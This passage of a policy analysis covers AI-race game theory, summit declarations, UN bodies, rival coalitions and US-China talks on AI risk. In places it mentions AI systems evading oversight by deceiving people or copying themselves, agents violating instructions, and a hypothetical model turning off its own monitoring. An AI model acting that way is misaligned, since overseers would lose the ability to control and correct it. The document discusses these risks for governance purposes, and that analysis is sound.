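*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result for two countries such as the United States and China. The first to build AI that can do most human intellectual work receives A, and the second receives B. Two countries with the same strategy have equal chances of winning, but a cautious country has only a chance x of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating while the other country is cautious therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before counting the risk of catastrophe. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from catastrophe is below 2, and an assurance game if it is above 2.

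*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives a simpler rule. Mutual restraint becomes stable once racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad.

The post adds that the fear of losing the race never changes which game the two sides are in. That is correct in its model, but the fear does affect how much they need to trust each other. If falling behind were worth −10 instead of 0 in the right-hand column of the worked example, mutual restraint would still be stable, but to hold back, a state would have to be about 91% sure that its rival would too, up from 37.5%.

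In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By their formulas, two equally strong states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state will pause whatever the other does. Between those values, the result depends on trust.

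*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner takes nearly everything, a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter racing and can even widen the range of conditions in which states deploy early at an expected loss. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly assume that the prize is decisive but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think racing for it would itself raise the risk of war between great powers. The main disagreement seems to be whether a state that cares about survival should fear a rival's victory more than the race.

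### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Suppose one government believes the lower risks in the table and the other believes the higher ones. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would hold back if it trusted the first to do the same, but it expects the first to race, so it races too. By their own estimates they get 0.4 and −1.4, when each could have had 3. So one sceptical government is enough to prevent an agreement, however worried the other is.

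Governments can also end up in a race because they misjudge each other's beliefs. If both believe the higher risk estimates but each thinks the other believes the lower ones, each expects the other to race and so races too. To avoid this, they need to agree about the danger and know that they agree.

Public statements cannot easily establish whether a government believes the risk from AI is serious. A government that privately thought the risk was small would still want its rival to hold back, so it would have a reason to sound alarmed. The warning in Qiushi about human survival is therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. An act that put the country at a disadvantage, such as restricting its own leading developer, would be better evidence.

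Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their evidence is mostly American polls, open letters and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order that President Trump had rescinded before they wrote. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show that Washington and Beijing agree on how harmful losing control would be. Specialists still disagree. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI and calls a global pause unworkable.

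Uncertainty can undermine cooperation even when people don't disagree. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a disastrous threshold. When players do not know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a register in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Governments that disagree about the probability of an event might still agree on how to respond to it, and each would learn what to expect from the other. Abraham and colleagues add that each side needs a way to check what the other is doing, because in all their models a country that expects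 its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that both governments would rather hold back together than race together, but some may not. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, while two safe players earn 59 each. Racing together is worse only if the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. A government that expects great benefits from fast development and little danger may see no dilemma, in which case better verification would not persuade it to hold back.

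The two states in the example are also identical. Real rivals may be months or years apart, and Roussel and colleagues find that the leader may then prefer to pause while the follower races to overtake it. The example leaves out who is racing as well. A government that trusts its own developers more than its rival's may believe that winning makes the world safer, and a rival that believes the same about itself will race for the same reason.

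States also make these choices repeatedly, which can help. If each side can see when the other accelerates and can respond, the threat of a renewed race gives both a reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues point out that this threat weakens as the decisive breakthrough gets closer, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. When risk is low, they race. When risk is high, the leader eventually stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist. Restraint is harder when companies can hide new abilities until they release a product, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone reacts. This finding matters for states too, because companies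 now have the strongest models before the public sees them.

### Four kinds of agreement compared

States could make agreements about AI that differ as much from one another as they do from the agreement on internet names. Safety testing methods, incident alerts and limits on development each give a state different reasons to stay or leave:

| Agreement | Who bears the cost of leaving? | Is cheating visible? | Who operates the system? | What secrets must parties share? |
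|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root names | The leaver's own users and businesses, within days | Yes, because lookups give conflicting answers | ICANN and independent server operators | None, because the root is public |
| Safety testing methods | Mostly the leaver's developers, who may have to repeat tests abroad | Partly, since a method can be public while its use is not | Government institutes, developers and outside evaluators | Few, apart from dangerous test questions |
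| Incident alerts | Mainly other countries, which get no warning | Seldom, unless the incident spreads or someone leaks it | Developers, who usually find out first, and governments | Some, such as details of a flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Limits on development | States that kept the limit, and everyone if a catastrophe follows | Seldom, since data centres are visible but their workloads are not | Companies that compete with one another, and armed forces | Many, including training methods and unreleased models |

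Testing methods are the part of AI safety most like internet names. Laboratories in different countries benefit from measuring the same thing in the same way, and a government that uses a common method can still decide which models to allow, much as China filters websites without leaving the common root. But a country that leaves a common testing method loses little. An American company that sells nothing in China is barely affected if Chinese testers use another method, so the two countries' methods could diverge without anyone noticing much harm.

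Incident alerts are harder because most of the harm from reporting falls on the country that reports. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days. A government that reported that its leading developer had lost control of a model could expect similar treatment. Mengesha describes two measures that help in other fields. International health rules set reporting deadlines, which give governments less room to hesitate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms in an emergency. Regular exchanges also help, since a country that conceals its own accidents may stop hearing about those in other countries.

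Limits on AI development have almost none of the DNS root's advantages. A state that broke one might gain a lead before its rivals found out. AI developers also lack the neutrality that was part of why ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request during the war. They are competing in the AI race themselves, and they answer to governments that want to win it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, the company complied the same day.

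Fear of catastrophe could, in principle, sustain these limits as fear of losing email and customers sustains the root. But the prospect of catastrophe deters only governments that think it likely enough, whereas a business that disappears from the internet notices immediately, whatever its government believes.

### The argument over internet analogies

People who have worked on internet governance disagree about how much its lessons apply to AI safety. An article in Communications of the ACM calls for an "IETF for AI" and neutral stewardship, on the grounds that no company or government owns the internet's protocols while a few companies dominate AI. Such a body could probably set common formats for test results. But a developer could ignore it and train a larger model without being cut off the way a network that ignores the IETF is cut off from the internet.

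Charles Mok, a former chair of one of ICANN's regional user groups, rejects the wider comparison in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026). Domain names have to resolve in only one way, and people once aspired to a single internet, but Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments want more models to choose from. This is a strong argument against a single authority over AI, but it does not rule out common rules for competing models, like the safety rules that all airlines follow.

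CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, a reply to Mok, also rejects ICANN as a template. It argues that ICANN was right to manage the internet's addressing system and leave content alone. That supports a narrow mandate more than it counts against learning from the internet.

Konstantinos Komaitis, who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, drew lessons for AI from internet governance in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023), including the need to involve civil society and the Global South from the start. His *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), written after the UN dialogue in Geneva, argues that the internet's builders shared the aim of connecting every network, while governments cannot agree what AI governance is for. He still recommends the internet's division of labour among engineers, companies and governments for AI.

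There was more disagreement over the early internet than this suggests. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how, in the 1980s, the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers backed a rival to TCP/IP called OSI. OSI's designers also wanted networks to connect, but they tried to finish detailed specifications before anyone had working software. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing the OSI standards were sending their email over TCP/IP. The shared aim had not been enough to settle the dispute, and TCP/IP won because it was a working system that people already used. AI safety has no equivalent yet, because no developer has a method of controlling very capable models that works so well that others would lose by not adopting it.

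In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller objects to treating AI as a separate subject, arguing that every problem people attribute to it arose earlier with the internet and other computing. Even loss of control has some precedent. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers. But a capable AI system might work out new ways to avoid removal, which the worm could not do.

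The analogy is strongest for the protocols that AI agents use to reach tools, people and one another. Bucknall and colleagues study the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and later donated to a foundation whose founders include OpenAI and Google. Developers who use it don't have to write a separate connection for every tool, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential servers for it. The internet took about two decades to reach that number. At a 2025 session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's core protocols, stressed that AI and the internet are very different but pointed to communication between agents as common ground.

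Such a protocol could include safety features, such as a way to identify who is responsible for an agent. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep those features, because leaving the protocol would cut their agents off from other people's tools. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the features have to be built in early, since the internet's designers neglected security and engineers have spent decades trying to add it. Rival standards are also possible. The US government says its initiative on agents should cement American dominance, while the ITU and a Chinese state academy are working on their own standards. Even a universal protocol would govern only agents that connect to other systems, so it would not restrain a developer training a more powerful model in private.

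## Coalitions over AI since 2023

Rivals can restrain themselves more easily if they agree about the danger and know that they agree. Declarations from four AI summits since 2023 give some public evidence of whether governments agree, because each government had to decide whether to sign. The United States and China both signed the first declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and have both signed only one other, which does not contain the word "risk".

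### Four summit declarations

| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Wording on the gravest dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign | "severe risks", including models that evade human oversight |
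| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and regional bodies | Refused | Signed | A brief reference to the earlier safety summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed | None, apart from "potential security aspects" |

At Bletchley Park, governments including those of China, India, Brazil, Israel and Saudi Arabia signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control". According to *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), participants thought loss of control was among the most pressing risks, and many said the problem required countries to "look beyond traditional groupings".

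The declaration was easy to sign because it allowed national approaches to differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" and placed no specific duty on anyone. The next day a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should test new models before release. So even in 2023, when rivals agreed on how to describe the danger, practical cooperation on it was mostly among allies.

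Six months later, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) was more exact and described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers came close to a real commitment, because they planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

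China took part in the ministers' meetings but stayed out of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, also did not sign, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The day before, the leaders of only ten countries and the EU had issued a separate text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The ten countries were the United States and nine of its allies or close partners. China may have stayed out because the agreement's wording was more exact, or it may have had other reasons.

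France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and gave it a broader economic agenda. The declaration's signatories promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They set no thresholds for severe risk. RUSI reports that participants hastily organised presentations on companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris.

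Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, the Law Gazette reported. The US government gave no official reason, but it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. RUSI cites a Times report that Washington had insisted on keeping existential risk, environmental harm and the United Nations out of the text. If that report is correct, American negotiators helped to remove existential risk from a statement that their government then refused to sign.

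A refusal to sign is therefore a poor measure of how much a government worries about AI. Britain refused because it wanted more about security in the text, while China signed a text that required little of it.

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. An unusually wide group of rivals endorsed its declaration, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing from the list of endorsers published with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration. But the text contains neither "safety" nor "catastrophic". Governments at Bletchley had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent, whereas in New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential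 security aspects remains important".

The New Delhi text also promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) suggests that this soft language made the text acceptable to Washington, which had not changed its view of international rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and that a focus on "speculative risks" would hold developing countries back. He offered them American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty" and said of the data centres American companies would build for them, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, the same administration cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

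Little else at the summit made up for the missing language. Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that China was almost absent because the meeting fell in the week of Chinese New Year. The Indian government announced voluntary "frontier AI commitments", but these concerned data on how people use AI and better performance in neglected languages. They did not explicitly mention the earlier efforts to coordinate governments' response to AI's dangers.

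The record since Bletchley suggests that states have found it hard to win broad support for declarations that describe catastrophic risk clearly. Trump's return to office explains part of this, but China had already stayed out of the Seoul statement while President Biden was in power. Each host also chose its own theme, and four declarations are too few to separate these causes. The absence of catastrophic risk from a declaration also doesn't show that the governments endorsing it have stopped worrying about it. Finland, France and the Netherlands all endorsed the New Delhi text and then signed the Paris declaration on AI safety nine months later. But the United States and China no longer state the danger jointly, at least in the summit declarations.

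### The UN panel and dialogue

Scientists have had more success than governments at agreeing across these divisions. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and include two from the United States, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran, Israel and India.

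The United States forced a recorded vote in February 2026 on the list of members for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Its representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

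American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia on the UN's AI panel, as The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* noted. The vote was a clear defeat for the American position but only modest evidence of support for safety rules, because the panel can assess research but cannot regulate anyone, and states wanted different things from it. China asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue", Britain stressed scientific rigour and open procedures, and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, wanted a fair part in shaping AI governance.

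The panel published its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July. The panel's members warn that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They add that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence is accumulating that AI agents violate their instructions. This brings loss of control back into a text that Americans, Chinese and Russians worked on together. But the panel uses "catastrophic" loosely. Its examples of misuse include fraud and disinformation as well as biotechnology, so it would be hard to derive a narrow core of rules from that passage.

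The panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the launch, the morning after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*.

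That defence is sensible, because experts from rival countries can more easily agree that a control method is unreliable than that their governments should admit inspectors. Ressa also said that consensus had pulled the report towards the centre, so it represents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But no government has to accept even that minimum. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also avoids prescribing policy, but governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The AI panel's members wrote their report in about six weeks and take sole responsibility for it.

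Ressa expected governments to do the prescribing at the Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. One of its four plenaries covered safe and trustworthy AI, and another human oversight. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. The United States had voted against the panel and called the dialogue an overreach, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

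The meeting imposed no obligations concerning catastrophic risk. At a private forum afterwards, some experts thought it had given governments in the Global South their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance, while others found it too abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, but the scientific panel's members will serve until February 2029. Unless the Assembly authorises further sessions, the panel will continue producing evidence after the meetings that were supposed to act on it have ended.

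### The Shanghai and Washington groups

China and the United States have meanwhile built smaller groups of their own. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, and its stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

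Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that ten of WAICO's founders, about a third, are African and twelve are Asian, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. This counts against the view of some participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe, who thought WAICO had attracted few African members. Their claims that no Western country had joined and that WAICO had made no clear commitments were better supported.

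WAICO seems to attract countries by offering practical help. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, new cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultation, so China was offering what many of them had asked for.

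The US State Department coordinates the American counterpart, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. The new partners were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Kazakhstan, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU. The summit also produced a joint statement on AI opportunity, in which 35 countries, including the United States, supported a pro-growth approach.

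The ten joined while the American order still kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account say many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. The June cut-off may therefore have drawn some countries closer to Washington, at least formally, although it also gave them a reason to develop alternatives.

| Body or statement | Membership | Purpose | Duty concerning catastrophic risk |
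|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Reports on risks but makes no recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Discuss AI governance | None |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Cooperation on AI development and governance | No specific duty announced |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | No specific duty announced |
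| AI Opportunity statement | 35 countries | Support a pro-growth approach to AI | No specific duty announced |

### Blocs or hedges?

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. In between, it was represented on a new AI commission under the ITU, which includes heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then went to Shanghai and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

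Kazakhstan's choices can be explained without assuming any particular view about AI safety. It borders both Russia and China, exports minerals that Western industries want, and has long tried to avoid depending on a single power. The American group might help it sell minerals and obtain chips, while the Chinese one offers training and models. A country that joins both can also use one side's offer to seek a better one from the other.

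Other countries combine memberships in less obvious ways. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue less than two weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. Costa Rica, another new member, had led the negotiations jointly with Spain on the resolution that created the UN panel. The United States welcomed both countries into Pax Silica despite objecting to the UN bodies they had helped to build. Indonesia signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which include warnings about control, and later became a founding member of WAICO.

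The two groups look like blocs if one considers only their leaders and closest partners. No Western country belongs to WAICO, and China and Russia are outside Pax Silica. Many of the other members seem to be hedging, much as the states between the two camps did around the Dubai split.

Hedging is easy at present because neither group requires much of its members. That could change if membership started to determine who gets the most advanced chips. The State Department plans to fund a system that checks the origin of chips and minerals and speeds up their shipment, beginning with a trial in Panama. If it later refused faster shipment to any country whose data centres also used Chinese equipment, Kazakhstan would have to decide which membership mattered more. Until members face such a choice, joint membership shows that the groups are loose but reveals little about how loyal their members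 would be in a serious dispute.

### Safety as a condition of membership

Neither group is known to have made safety a condition of joining. WAICO aims for AI to be "safe", but a member could share that aim without testing a model or reporting an accident. Pax Silica deals with security of supply, which matters to a country that fears losing its supply of chips but doesn't stop a developer from losing control of a model.

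The founders have little reason to propose stricter terms. If WAICO required its members to report any loss of control by a frontier developer, most of the burden would fall on China, because few other members have such developers. If Pax Silica supplied chips only to members whose developers could shut down their models, the United States would have the most work to do. Each country would be writing rules mainly for its own companies, and its rival's companies would not be bound by them.

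A condition could still be useful in countries without frontier developers. A member with large data centres could require their operators to protect model weights from theft, keep records of very large training runs and cut power to a system that its owner could no longer stop. These duties would cost less than an international inspection regime, and the country would keep authority over its own territory. They would also close a loophole that developers could exploit by moving risky work abroad.

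Both groups currently compete mainly by offering access. A demanding safety condition would make membership less attractive, especially if the other group had none. Washington and Beijing could avoid this problem by imposing the same condition in both groups, but they would first have to agree on it.

### Middle powers

"Middle powers" usually means countries with enough wealth or influence to affect international politics but far less power than the United States or China. Perrigo reported that many of their delegates at New Delhi worried about relying on American technology after Trump threatened to take Greenland by force and questioned the NATO alliance. In a speech at Davos the month before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged middle powers to act together.

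Smaller governments have coordinated best on setting up forums for discussion. Spain and Costa Rica guided the resolution on the UN panel through the General Assembly, and El Salvador and Estonia ran the first dialogue. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, and Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027. This work gives smaller governments influence over what states discuss, but so far little over what frontier developers do.

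Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that the rest of the world lacks leverage because almost all frontier development takes place in the United States, with a little in China. He is largely right about models but too pessimistic about the supply chain. The UN panel notes that a small number of countries control critical inputs for AI chips. One is the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

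The Dutch government belongs to Pax Silica and signed the Paris declaration on AI safety in November 2026. In theory, it could make its cooperation on supply chains depend on safety commitments from the countries that want the chips. There is no public sign that it has tried. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate, and the Netherlands would be taking a large commercial risk for a benefit that every country would share. Several suppliers acting together would be in a stronger position, but Pax Silica organises some of them around American priorities.

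Middle powers also disagree about what they want. India used its summit to promote wider access and development, and the summit's declaration left out the risks that Britain had put at the centre of Bletchley. Britain is now trying to bring human control of AI back to the G20 with its proposed Manchester Compact. France has been on both sides, pushing safety to the margins of its own summit in 2025 and then joining the Paris declaration the following year. Even if middle powers united, they would have to decide whether to use their influence to obtain AI or to limit it.

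The Paris declaration offers a partial way around their weakness, because its nine governments reached an agreement with AI companies without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Companies want customers, public contracts and sites for data centres, so middle powers have something to bargain with. The developers that signed the declaration promised shutdown mechanisms for models within their control, which is more specific than anything in the New Delhi text. But a company's own government could order it to break such a promise, and Anthropic's compliance in June suggests that the company would obey.

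## The United States and China as a test

Most of the companies that could lose control of a frontier model answer to the US or Chinese government, so an agreement between those two would matter more than a declaration by middle powers. The two governments have discussed AI risk on and off since 2024, through a change of American president and repeated disputes over chips.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

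The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, which also included several other ministries and the internet regulator. The governments published separate accounts, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The American government said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither announced any specific action.

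The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration, and American analysts disagree about what went wrong. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the conversation drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks were run on both sides by generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them.

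Six months after Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the pledge. According to Asia Society, the pledge was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in mid-2026.

The Lima statement is clear that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But it probably required neither side to give anything up, since no leader is known to have wanted a machine to launch them. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement also gave neither side a way to check the other's command systems.

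### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI risk resumed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. None of the organisations that got access for defensive work were Chinese, and Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank. President Trump visited Beijing the next month.

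The two governments described the visit differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

American confirmation came in interviews quoted by Geopolitechs. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up "a protocol" on best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state groups. Guo had announced only a dialogue, so the protocol may have been an American hope rather than an agreement between the two leaders.

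A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. But Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted four months later that the leaders had signed nothing on AI and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there.

### Washington, September 2026

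The new dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks, and the teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

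Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the morning of their summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI must always be "under human control", Roytburg reported.

At the end of the visit, the two governments published almost identical texts about AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November", and the Chinese State Council said "in November".

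The other difference was the name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But specialists use the term for systems far more capable than people, so an American official who read it that way could think the channel was for much rarer events than a Chinese official did.

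Neither text specifies which risks the dialogue will cover or who will lead it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026). The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and could hardly agree with that, but the two sides still arranged to talk.

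### What counts as an incident?

The September texts do not define an incident or specify what one government must tell the other. Bessent's proposal was limited to national security. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested using the channel for fast-moving incidents that cross borders or might (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

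Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, offered the broadest list shortly before the summit, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). It includes major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures of critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Four invented events show how much depends on the definition:

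| Event | Affects national security (Bessent) | Crosses borders or might (Sheehan) | On Xiao's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to disable American hospitals | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased model in an American laboratory turns off its monitoring, and staff stop it within an hour | Unclear | Only if it could have got out | Yes |
| Faulty AI software cuts power to a Chinese province | Probably | Only if other countries use the software | Yes |
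| A developer's model finds a serious flaw in software that both countries use | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

The laboratory case is the most relevant to loss of control, and only Xiao's list clearly includes it. But the list would need a severity threshold, since frontier models often behave unexpectedly and neither government would want a call about each case.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, would start without a detailed definition. Under what Chan calls "selective sharing", each side would offer limited information about incidents that worry it, including some already public. This would be easy to begin, but each government could leave out its most embarrassing accidents.

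The channel could also help in a crisis that both sides already know about. Xiao warns that a government might mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank during a test. Washington could call to say it was an accident, but it would have reason to say so even if it had ordered the attack. To be convincing, it would probably have to share records of what the agents had done, which the September texts do not require.

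### Competition in the same months

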